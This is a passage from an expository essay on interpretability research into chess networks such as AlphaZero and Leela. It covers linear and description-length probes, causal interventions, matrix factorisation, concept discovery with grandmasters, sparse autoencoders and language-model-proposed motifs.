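McGrath and colleagues give a hypothetical example of a concept that the network represents perfectly but the probe reads badly. One of the 256 channels has the value 1 on the square of any queen that the side to move can capture, and 0 everywhere else. A probe could compute the concept exactly by giving each of the channel's 64 values a weight of 1 and adding them up.

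The L1 penalty prevents this. For simplicity, leave out the constant b and the function σ, and assume that there is at most one such queen. Let qₛ be the share of positions with a capturable queen on square s, and wₛ the probe's weight for that square. The probe then minimises:

Σ qₛ(1 − wₛ)² + λ Σ |wₛ|

The best weight is 1 − λ/(2qₛ), or zero if that is negative. The table shows the result for the two values of λ that the study used for yes/no concepts.

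| Share of positions with a capturable queen on the square | Weight at λ = 0.01 | Weight at λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.92 | 0.17 |
| 2% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.4% | 0 | 0 |

In a balanced set, half of the positions contain a capturable queen, so each of the 64 squares holds one in about 0.8% of positions on average. Even with the smaller penalty, the probe misses queens on the rarest squares, although the network encodes them as clearly as queens on other squares.

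The real probe for queen captures scores high, so the penalty can't have lowered its score this much. The example is more relevant to the concepts whose probes failed, especially the pawn concepts.

One remedy is a denser probe, for example one trained with a penalty on squared weights, but it would overfit more. Another is to sum each channel over the whole board before probing. This reduces the probe's input from 16,384 numbers to 256, and a single weight would be enough to detect the capturable queen. However, summing discards location, which many other concepts depend on.

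Non-linear probes are more controversial. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reports that some researchers want the most complex probe available, because it gives the best estimate of how much information the network holds. Others prefer simple probes, because a complex one may infer features that the network itself never uses.

The first view is a problem in chess because a powerful enough probe could calculate king safety from the board by itself. Hewitt and Liang point out that a probe's results depend on its own abilities as well as on the representation it receives. Anyone who uses a stronger probe on AlphaZero should therefore also train it on the raw board and on the untrained network, and count only the improvement over both.

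McGrath and colleagues mention description-length probes as another possible improvement. These measure how much effort a probe needs as well as its final performance. The measure is based on a hypothetical sender, who knows both the activations and the concept's value in every position, and a receiver, who knows only the activations. The sender has to transmit the values in as few bits as possible.

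In one version of the method, the sender transmits a small first block of values uncompressed. Both sides train the same probe on that block, and the sender uses the probe's predictions to compress the next one. They then retrain the probe on everything sent so far and repeat the process for each new block. A value to which the probe gave a probability of p takes −log₂ p bits to send, which is 0.15 bits for a confident correct prediction (p = 0.9) and 1 bit for a coin toss (p = 0.5). If the network represents the concept clearly, the probe learns it from a few examples and the whole message is short. If the probe has to compute the concept itself, it needs many more examples, and its bad early predictions make the message long.

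Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, applied this to the language model ELMo and the random tags of Hewitt and Liang. The real parts of speech took 115 kilobits to transmit and the random tags 717, more than six times as many. Accuracy differed much less: a probe with two hidden layers was 97.3% accurate on the real parts of speech and 89.4% on the random tags.

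For AlphaZero, the method could show that king safety is easier to learn from block 10 than from the raw board, without requiring a sparse probe. It wouldn't rule out confounders, because a clearly encoded attack on the queen would also give a short message if it correlated with king safety.

### Stockfish and AlphaZero may value things differently

Some concepts, such as whether both sides have a rook or queen on the same open file, are facts about the board. Stockfish's threats term also contains judgement, because programmers decided how many points each kind of threat is worth. A low probe score for threats could mean that AlphaZero doesn't compute them, or that it computes them and values them differently.

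McGrath and colleagues have evidence that the network computes threats. Their probes for specific threats are accurate, and a pattern they found in block 3 without using probes appears to count how many of the opponent's pieces can move to each square.

However, a difference in values alone doesn't lower the score. The probe's weights are fitted, so if the activations contained each threat separately, the probe could add them up using Stockfish's weights. Suppose that two kinds of threat, a and b, are independent and have equal variance, and that Stockfish's term is 2a + b. Then r² is 1 if the network holds a and b separately, but 0.64 if it holds only its own total, a + 2b, which has a correlation of 4/5 with Stockfish's term.

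The explanation therefore works only if AlphaZero has already merged the threats into a judgement of its own, which would fit the decline of the threats score in later blocks. Probing for each component of Stockfish's threats term would test this. If AlphaZero does merge them, the components should be readable in the early blocks and harder to separate in later ones.

If a high score shows that AlphaZero has the human concept, and a low score shows that it has a better version, no result could count against the claim. The claim that AlphaZero values the concept differently needs separate evidence, such as a finding that its version predicts game results better than Stockfish's formula does. The outliers in the total score, where White could take Black's queen, are limited evidence for this, because those errors follow a pattern that a chess player can recognise.

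The human concepts can also be defined in different ways. McGrath and colleagues call their choice of Stockfish 8 as the ground truth arbitrary, because other engines, other versions of Stockfish and individual grandmasters would assess positions differently. Probing for several engines' definitions of king safety would show how much the probe's score depends on the definition.

### How high is high enough?

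No value of r² marks the point where a concept goes from absent to present, as McGrath and colleagues acknowledge. One reason is that very different networks can get the same score. Suppose that half of all queen captures cover three squares or fewer. One network detects all of these and none of the longer ones, while another has vague information about captures at every distance. On a balanced test set, a probe could be right 75% of the time for both networks, and so score 0.5 for each.

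Splitting the test positions by distance would show the difference. McGrath and colleagues suggest something similar for composite concepts. If a probe is accurate in half the positions and completely wrong in the rest, researchers can look for what the failures have in common and refine the concept to match the network.

They compare scores across blocks and checkpoints instead of setting a threshold, and regard sharp jumps to high values as the best evidence. This seems reasonable, because a jump between two checkpoints can't be explained by something that applies equally to both, such as a probe being able to read the concept from the board anyway.

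A jump in a concept's score doesn't rule out a confounder that AlphaZero learned at the same time. Many scores rise around step 32,000. If the network learned at that point which squares each piece attacks, the scores for dozens of concepts that depend on attacks would rise together, whether or not it computed any of those concepts. The plots for the 209 concepts are therefore far from independent.

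### Readable but unused

A probe is trained separately from the network, and Belinkov points out that its training takes no account of the network's task. A property can therefore be readable even if the network doesn't use it. He describes an experiment in which researchers trained language models on data where a linguistic property had the same value in every example. Knowing the property couldn't help with the task, but probes could still predict it from the models' activations.

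AlphaZero's residual design makes such leftovers likely, because information can travel all the way to block 20 even if no block needs it.

Probes can read concepts in Maia-2, a chess network that imitates human players of a given rating, even when its moves don't reflect them. *Playing Dumb* examines positions where Maia-2 blunders at low ratings but finds the best move at high ones. Probes read the concepts about equally well at every rating, but at the ratings where Maia-2 blunders, 93.7% of its moves don't address the relevant concept, as moving or defending a threatened piece would.

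The researchers then retrained only the final layer, separately for each of 71 concepts. In the lowest rating band, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%, so the activations already contained enough information for much stronger play. A probe on the original network could not have shown that its final layer used so little of this information.

The value regression, which predicts the value head's output from Stockfish's terms, comes closer to testing whether AlphaZero uses a concept. It shows that AlphaZero's evaluation tends to rise and fall with a term such as king safety, even after accounting for the other five. But the regression doesn't include the network's activations, so it can't show that the evaluation depends on what the probe reads from them. Mobility could get a positive weight even if the network never counts attacked squares. For instance, the network might give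 higher values to positions where pieces have left the back rank, which usually makes them more mobile.

AlphaZero might still use a concept whose regression weight is near zero, since the concept could affect its choice of move through the policy head, which the regression doesn't include.

### Why not change the concept and see what happens?

An intervention would be the natural way to settle whether AlphaZero uses a concept. Researchers would change only that concept and check whether the network's output changes, but in chess they can rarely change one concept without changing something else.

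McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen pinned to its king. In one such position, Black has a king on e8 and a queen on e7, White has a rook on e1, the squares between the queen and the rook are empty, and it is Black's move. White threatens to take the queen. If we move the queen off the file to make it safe, or remove it from the board, the rook gives check. Removing it also reduces Black's material by nine points. Blocking the file with a pawn avoids the check, but it ends the pin and changes the pawn count and the mobility of several pieces. Any change in AlphaZero's output could come from these side effects.

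The alternative is to leave the position alone and edit the activations that seem to encode the concept. This tests more directly whether the network uses them, but McGrath and colleagues warn that it may push the network far outside its usual states, so that the later blocks produce nonsense. For example, AlphaZero's activations after each block always lie between 0 and 15, and a large edit could easily move some of them out of that range.

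An edit that uses only normal values can still produce an abnormal combination. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a simple case. Suppose two activations vary together so that all their natural states lie within a circle of radius r around zero. Taking the first number from the natural state (r, 0) and the second from the natural state (0, r) gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the centre and so outside the circle. Similarly, an edited chess network might represent a queen as safe and, at the same time, a rook as about to take it.

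They also found that three common editing methods shift activations away from their natural distribution in practice. The shift is harmless if it doesn't affect the later layers. For example, if the next layer multiplies the activations by a matrix W, adding a vector v with Wv = 0 doesn't change the result. But a shift can also activate pathways that are normally inactive, and the network may then produce the output the researchers predicted for a different reason. So an edit can be misleading whether or not it seems to work.

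A related approach is to delete a property from the activations and measure the damage, as *Amnesic Probing* (2020) does with language models. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) sets out the full test in four parts. For queen captures in AlphaZero, they would be:

1. A probe can read the concept from the activations.
2. The network chooses worse moves after researchers delete the concept.
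3. Its moves get worse than they do after the deletion of the same amount of random information.
4. Adding the concept back explicitly restores most of the original performance.

The third condition is needed because almost any deletion does some damage. But confounding is a problem here too, because deleting everything that linearly predicts queen captures also deletes part of whatever correlates with them, such as attacks in general.

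McGrath and colleagues ran none of these tests on AlphaZero. They explain in PNAS that they preferred an analysis that doesn't assume a causal graph, because such a graph could misrepresent how the network works.

### Causal tests on open chess networks

Researchers have since run causal tests on Leela. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* uses about 22,500 puzzles that Leela's network solves and a weaker version doesn't. For each puzzle, the researchers looked for a small edit to the board that changed Leela's choice of move but had little effect on the weaker network. They then copied activations from the edited position into the original one, a single square at a time. In layer 10, copying the activations for the square where the player's second move would land reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability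 from 50% to 13%. Excluding the edited square and the first move's destination, the most influential other square reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* also found effects for the player's third and fourth moves. Probes could read the opponent's replies too, but copying activations gave no clear evidence that Leela relied on them, so some readable information may go unused.

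A computation can also influence the output without deciding it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* collected 8,648 puzzles where an intermediate layer of Leela's network prefers the winning move but the final output doesn't. The tests for look-ahead gave much the same results as in solved puzzles, so the network had evidently computed the continuation. But its late layers increasingly favour safe moves, and 87.3% of these puzzles involve a sacrifice. When the researchers steered the activations at layer 13 towards giving less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of these puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the steering gained 519 solutions and lost 129. The training objective doesn't seem to be the cause, because a search with the training settings gave the winning move 93.1% of its visits on average. The cause is more likely a learned preference for safety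 that helps the network in most games but overrides the correct solution in these puzzles. In AlphaZero, most concepts reach their peak readability by block 10, so something similar could happen in the remaining ten blocks.

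## What do probes miss when people choose the concepts?

Probe scores for most human concepts level off after about block 10, so the later blocks may, as McGrath and colleagues point out, compute something that isn't on their list of concepts. The network could represent an important concept that nobody thought to list, and none of the 209 sets of probes would detect it.

A longer list of concepts would add only ideas that people already have. The alternative is to find recurring patterns in the activations first and then work out what they mean.

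### Breaking the activations into 36 patterns

McGrath and colleagues tried this with non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a large table of numbers as the product of two smaller ones. After each block, the activations for one position form a table with 64 rows (the squares) and 256 columns (the channels). The researchers stacked the tables for 10,000 positions into one table Z and looked for the tables Ω and F that minimise

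‖Z − ΩF‖², with no negative numbers in Ω or F

F contains 36 *factors*, each a fixed mixture of the 256 channels. Ω records how much of each factor is present on each square, so 36 numbers per square replace 256. With three channels and two factors, for example, the factors might be (1, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 1). A square with activations (2, 5, 1) then contains two units of the first factor and one of the second. Because nothing is negative, factors add and never cancel, so each one is easier to examine separately.

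To interpret a factor, the researchers took 50 randomly chosen positions and shaded each square by how strongly the factor was present there. Some of the pictures were easy to read. Certain factors map the diagonal moves available to one side. In the first block, the map covers only moves of up to three squares, all towards the upper right of the board, which fits the idea that the network needs several blocks to work out long moves. Another factor seems to rate the squares that the side to move can reach. In one position, it is strong on d2, where the opponent has left a queen undefended. This factor may be involved in choosing a move, a process that none of the 209 concepts describes.

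The 20 blocks have 36 factors each, or 720 in total, and most of those in the later blocks remain unexplained. McGrath and colleagues suggest that 36 may be the wrong number, that a late factor may be too complex to understand without tracing it back to earlier ones, or that the numbers stored for a square may no longer describe that square. The last possibility would make the shaded boards meaningless, and it seems plausible for late blocks because information has had time to travel across the whole board by then.

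The method also favours common patterns because it minimises total error. A pattern that appears on one square in ten has far more influence than an equally strong one that appears on one in 10,000. With only 36 factors, the method could easily miss an unusual strategic idea, which is the kind a list of human concepts is most likely to lack.

People also use their own concepts at the end of the process, when someone looks at 50 boards and recognises "diagonal moves". McGrath and colleagues accept that such a label is definitive only after a quantitative test, ideally one that changes the input.

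### What makes a single activation rise?

They also examined individual activations, by calculating how each one varies with the pieces on the board:

cov(z, x) = E[zx] − E[z]E[x]

Here z is the activation, x is 1 if a particular piece stands on a particular square and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over 1.4 million positions from grandmaster games. If an activation averages 0.5 overall but 2 in the 10% of positions with a bishop on e4, its covariance with that bishop is 0.1 × 2 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15.

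In the first block, some activations rise when either a bishop or a queen stands on a certain square, and others when a rook or a queen does. These activations apparently group pieces by how they move. One activation responds to opposing pawns in the centre in all 20 blocks, so the network seems to carry this information throughout. Another at first responds to an enemy bishop in the centre, later correlates with an enemy pawn on e4, and in the last blocks correlates with a knight on c3 that attacks e4.

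These covariance pictures can mislead because they include pieces that the activation can't detect. One activation in the first block responds to a row of pieces on d3, e3 and f3, but its picture also shows rooks in two corners of the board. The rooks appear because the formation occurs mostly in openings, when they haven't moved yet.

Covariance can also miss a pattern completely. For example, an activation might be 1 when exactly one of two pieces is present and 0 otherwise. If each piece is present in half of all positions, independently of the other, the activation's covariance with the presence of either piece is ¼ − ½ × ½ = 0, although the two pieces together fully determine it. Later blocks can build many such combinations, so the method is probably least informative about the part of the network where the human concepts no longer explain the activations.

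### Using the search to find new concepts

Neither method accounts for which patterns matter for good play. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) started from that question in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. Five of the six authors had worked on the earlier study, and the project's preprint described teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters. They call machine knowledge M and human knowledge H, and they wanted concepts from M − H, which only the machine has. Their example is move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which surprised Lee and the commentators.

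They treat a concept as a direction v in the activations of one layer, and they use AlphaZero's search to find it. For a given position, the search produces a line of moves that AlphaZero prefers and other lines that it rejects. If an idea lies behind the preferred line, the activations along that line should contain more of it. This gives an optimisation problem:

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t ≤ T

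Here z⁺ₜ is the activations t moves into the preferred line, z⁻ₜ is those at the same depth in a rejected line, and T is the length of the line. Minimising the L1 norm keeps v sparse. If the plan works by preventing something, the inequality is reversed. The researchers ignored pairs of lines that the search had rated almost equally, since AlphaZero may have chosen between them arbitrarily. They also added rejected lines that branch off later, to narrow down the possible directions.

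A vector of zeros trivially solves the problem as printed, because it meets every condition and has the smallest possible norm. The actual calculation presumably required the preferred line to win by some margin. Suppose the margin is 1, there are two activations, and the preferred line exceeds the rejected one by (2, −1) at the first step and by (1, 0) at the second. The second step requires the first weight to be at least 1, and the vector with the smallest norm that meets both conditions is (1, 0).

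Finding such a vector is weak evidence of a concept. These layers have 16,384 activations, and a few search lines supply far fewer conditions. With so many weights to adjust, some vector will almost always satisfy every condition, whatever the reason for AlphaZero's preference. Schut and colleagues say that many of their vectors represent familiar concepts or apply to only one position. The case for new concepts therefore depends on how they filtered the candidates.

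### Is there anything in AlphaZero's games that human games lack?

Before filtering, the researchers checked which layers were likely to contain something new. They ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through the network, and calculated the rank of each set of activations. The rank is the number of independent directions in which the activations vary. For example, if one activation were always twice another, the two would add only one to the rank.

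| Part of the network | Rank, human games | Rank, AlphaZero's games | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| Layer 19 (end of the residual blocks) | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| Layer 20 (value head) | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Layer 21 (value head) | 86 | 88 | 256 |
| Layer 23 (policy head) | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

AlphaZero's games cover 412 more directions than human games at layer 19, or about 5%. There is no such difference in the input, so a greater variety of piece placements alone doesn't explain the extra directions, at least by a linear measure. Schut and colleagues take this as a sign that AlphaZero's games contain concepts missing from human games, and they searched for new concepts in layers 19 and 23.

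However, a direction isn't a concept, and the comparison has no error bars. Splitting the human games into two random halves and comparing their ranks would show how large a difference chance can produce. AlphaZero also trained on positions from its own games, so its activations may vary more on those positions because they are familiar. The totals also don't show how much the two sets of directions overlap, so human games could cover many directions that AlphaZero's games don't.

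### Two filters

The researchers first filtered the candidate vectors for teachability. For each vector, they collected *prototypes*, positions where the vector separates AlphaZero's preferred line from a rejected one. They used as a student the latest training checkpoint whose top move matched the final network's in less than 20% of the prototypes. They trained the student to match the final network's move probabilities on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. This filter eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

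On the concepts that Schut and colleagues show, student networks needed only 50 passes through a small set of prototypes to reach a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 training steps of self-play. Students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less. But the students trained on prototypes also did better than the other group on random positions, so part of their advantage may come from prototypes being more instructive in general rather than from a specific concept.

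The second filter was novelty. The researchers looked only at positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves, so that the concepts would be ones AlphaZero learned late. They then tested how well each vector could be rebuilt from k directions taken from human games, and from k directions taken from AlphaZero's games:

novelty = (error with human directions) − (error with AlphaZero's directions)

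They kept a vector only if this was positive for every k they tried, which removed another 27.1%. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates passed both filters.

This test may favour AlphaZero's side. The vectors came from positions in AlphaZero's games, so directions from those games may fit them better even when the idea is an old one. Running the same procedure on a familiar concept, such as the bishop pair, would help check for this. If it also came out as "novel", the score would mostly reflect where the positions came from.

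### What the grandmasters learned

Four grandmasters then tried to learn the surviving concepts. They were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023, in the preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*). Each player first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles, without labels or explanations, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

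| Grandmaster (anonymous) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four players improved. The study reports 36 to 48 puzzles per player, but this counts the first set twice because the players saw it again with the solutions. Only 24 to 31 answers per player were scored.

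Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. Of the 13 concepts, eight improved, three stayed the same and two got worse, for a total gain of 11 puzzles. The smallest spread that fits these figures is five gains of two puzzles, three gains of one and two losses of one, which gives a standard error of about 0.32. The average gain would then be at most 2.7 standard errors from zero instead of seven. The gain is still unlikely to be pure chance, but the evidence for it is much weaker.

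It is harder to say what the players learned. They had just seen at least a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, many of them strange to humans, and may simply have started looking for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but argue that players at this level are less easily influenced because they always look for non-obvious ideas. That may be right, but the experiment can't show it, because every player had studied the relevant concepts before solving the second set. For the computer students, training on random positions provided a comparison. The grandmasters could have been given a few puzzles from concepts they hadn't studied. Similar improvement on those would point to a general change in how they looked for moves.

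Matching AlphaZero's move is also a narrow definition of success. According to the preprint, players in the final phase often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose another, which counted as a failure. Conversely, a player could find the right move for a different reason. Using a strong engine to score each answer by how much it worsens the position would give credit for good alternatives. Reading the players' written reasoning could show whether they had understood the plan.

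### Concepts without names

In one puzzle, the grandmaster made the natural move, developing a bishop to e3. AlphaZero first puts the bishop on g5 and retreats to e3 after Black attacks it with a pawn move to h6. The advanced pawn weakens the squares around Black's king. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still stand better, a sacrifice that would lose without the pawn on h6.

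In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero moves its queen to d2 to prepare a pawn advance in front of its king. The grandmaster called that advance "not natural". On this concept, the grandmaster went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four.

The two plans don't obviously have much in common. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactical weaknesses to reach long-term and preventive goals, but they concede that it isn't clear what makes these examples a single concept. They also computed links between its vector and the vectors of familiar concepts, and the strongest were to space and recaptures, so their best description of the new concept still relies on familiar ones.

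Another concept seems to involve playing for space while behind in material. The grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before any teaching, but later missed the move in a new puzzle from the same concept. The preprint concludes that the player probably didn't learn the concept.

The study is reasonable evidence that very strong players can get better at predicting AlphaZero's moves after seeing a handful of examples. It is much weaker evidence that they learned 13 separate concepts, or that these concepts were new to chess. Schut and colleagues point out that a combination of known ideas can still be new, but then the boundary between M and H depends partly on how finely we divide up concepts.

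### Features that come with a test

A label is easier to trust if it makes predictions that can fail. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, applied this to a large Leela network that plays at grandmaster level without search. They trained simpler components to imitate the network's own layers. For one type of layer, the imitation works as follows:

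f = the K largest entries of (Ax + b), with all others set to zero

y = Df + d

Here x is the layer's input, y approximates its output, and the entries of f are called features. A, b, D and d are learned in training. Matrix factorisation used the same 36 factors to describe everything, whereas this method has thousands of features and uses only a few on any square, so a rare pattern can have its own feature. A similar method handles the attention layers.

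Three chess players rated the features' consistency on a scale from 1 to 5. The two kinds of feature averaged 4.15 and 3.73, while the network's individual neurons averaged 2.05. The researchers also wrote explicit rules for some features and checked them by computer.

| Interpretation of the feature | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| The player's own pawn | 100% | 100% |
| An enemy piece that a pawn can capture | 97.0% | 86.6% |
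| Squares that the player's bishop can reach | 98.7% | 85.8% |
| Squares along a rank that an enemy rook defends | 99.3% | 23.8% |
| A possible exchange of queens | 74.6% | 49.5% |
| A square where the enemy queen threatens mate | 67.0% | 10.0% |

Precision is the share of the feature's activations that fit the rule, and recall is the share of cases fitting the rule that activate the feature. When the mate-threat feature is active, there is usually a mate threat, but it is inactive for nine threats in ten. Lin and colleagues suspect that the network divides such ideas more finely than their rules do. If so, the human category "mate threat" covers several of the network's own categories, and a probe trained on the whole category wouldn't reveal the division.

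They also changed features to see whether the network's moves changed as expected from the labels. In one position, White can checkmate by taking the h7 pawn with the queen, but the network gives this move a probability of only 28.8%. Copying the rook-defence feature onto h7, as if a rook protected the pawn, reduced the probability to 9.3%. More surprisingly, deleting the feature for White's own pawn on g2, which has no part in the mate, raised the probability to 90.6%. Taking the real pawn off the board raised it to 91.7%, and this close match is good evidence that the feature represents the pawn, at least in this position.

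A feature can pass these tests only if somebody can write a rule for it. Lin and colleagues chose which features to list, and others remain hard to interpret. Language models might have automated the labelling, but they still struggle to produce reliable interpretations. The method therefore mostly confirms familiar concepts, and any unfamiliar ones would be among the features it leaves unexplained.

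### Letting language models propose the concepts

*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) automates the writing of rules with a method called BinProp. A language model proposes a *motif*, a short program that takes a position and returns true or false, and BinProp tests it on 100,000 winning and 100,000 losing positions. For example, "the player to move is ahead in material" is true in 61.5% of the winning positions and 5.5% of the losing ones, a gap of 56 percentage points. BinProp keeps a motif if the gap is more than one percentage point and the motif doesn't overlap too much with a better one. After 100 rounds with each of eight language models, it had 192 motifs.

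To explain why an engine prefers a move, BinProp picks motifs that tend to be true after that move and false after a weaker one. Press and Golubev test each motif on eight new positions where the preferred move's advantage is kept, eight that follow the weaker move, and eight where the preferred move is played but the advantage is later lost. A motif's score is the lowest of its three accuracies. Anthropic's Fable 5 averaged 0.03 when asked directly for explanations and 0.30 with BinProp, the best result in chess. In Go, where the motifs describe things like territory and stones in danger of capture, its average rose from 0.16 to 0.31.

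A program that answered at random would average about 0.35, because the score is the lowest of several accuracies that would each be around one half. Real motifs score lower, presumably because many are true in nearly all or nearly none of the test positions, which gives a score close to zero. The score is still useful, since sets of motifs with higher scores agreed more often with Stockfish about which continuation was better. Fifteen titled players preferred BinProp's explanations to the direct ones in 59.9% of 232 comparisons, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 48.5% to 70.9%, so they may have had no real preference.

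Most of the motifs are familiar, such as extra material, the bishop pair or a dangerous passed pawn, as we would expect from language models that learned about chess from human writing. A few are odd. One compares the two sides by the share of their legal moves that risk losing the moved piece. This resembles what players call having no safe moves, but few would think to measure it that way.

BinProp does not examine the engine's internals, so it can't show that a network computes any of these motifs. But each motif is a function from a position to a yes or no, which is what McGrath and colleagues mean by a concept, so researchers could train a probe for each of the 192 on Leela's activations. That would make the list of concepts much easier to extend, although the language models would still draw largely on human ideas.

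### Do we need new words?

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that human vocabulary is too narrow for systems like AlphaZero. Been Kim also co-wrote both AlphaZero studies. The paper's premise is that machines and people divide up the world differently, even where their concepts look alike. When researchers find something in a network that correlates with a human concept, they tend to give it the human name and then overlook the differences. A new word would remind them that the match is only partial. For instance, we might call what a probe finds "king safety-M" and treat its relation to king safety as an open question.

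New words would also make discussion easier. Chess players can talk efficiently about forks and pins because they share those terms, and Hewitt and colleagues expect that understanding AlphaZero will require a similar shared language. They argue that long descriptions in ordinary words wouldn't be enough, because paragraphs can't be combined the way short words can, as "house" is in "houseboat". They also doubt that human and machine concepts will converge as systems improve, because a system that surpasses people will have more ideas that people lack.

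The point about names is persuasive. Stockfish's network evaluates attacks on the king better than the hand-written formula for king safety, so one human label can hide a difference between them. The case for many alien concepts is weaker. Hewitt and colleagues rely on the grandmaster study for it and describe the concepts as successfully taught, which is too strong a claim for a study with 13 concepts and no comparison group. A new word also needs a reasonably clear meaning. If nobody can say what the bishop detour and the queen move to d2 have in common, a name for their shared concept would be hard to use correctly in a new position.

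Familiar concepts also have a practical use, because they are the best way to find out what a discovery method misses. Such a method always returns something, even when it misses a lot. *From States to Dynamics* (2026), a paper on a network that plays Othello, cites a report which, according to its title, found that sparse autoencoders, a relative of the method used on Leela, recovered only 9 of 180 board features. Without a list of all 180, researchers might have considered the nine a success.

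*Playing Dumb* uses known concepts to test the features that its sparse autoencoders found in Maia-2. The autoencoders produced 16,384 features for each of the network's two blocks. A low reconstruction error doesn't show that these features relate to chess, so the researchers also checked how well the best single feature matched each of 93 labelled concepts.

Schut and colleagues likewise tested their method on human concepts before looking for new ones. They used labelled positions to find a vector for each concept, then checked whether it ranked new positions correctly, which a random vector would do about half the time. At layer 19, the vectors were right 99% of the time for the presence of particular pieces, 92% for strategic themes and 76% for Stockfish's terms. Strengthening a strategic theme's vector inside AlphaZero also helped the network solve puzzles on that theme, and more accurate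 vectors helped more. This gives some evidence, which ordinary probing can't provide, that AlphaZero's choice of move depends on these vectors. But the test used labels and single positions, whereas the search for new concepts had no labels and used whole lines of play, so the test results don't guarantee that the search succeeds.

Checking against human concepts can also bring back the bias towards what people already recognise. *Playing Dumb* kept the version of each autoencoder that best matched the 93 concepts, which is sensible for its purpose but could favour familiar features. To reduce this risk, researchers could tune a method on half of the known concepts and count how many of the other half it finds. If it found most of them, they would have more reason to trust it when it also found a pattern that no chess player could name.
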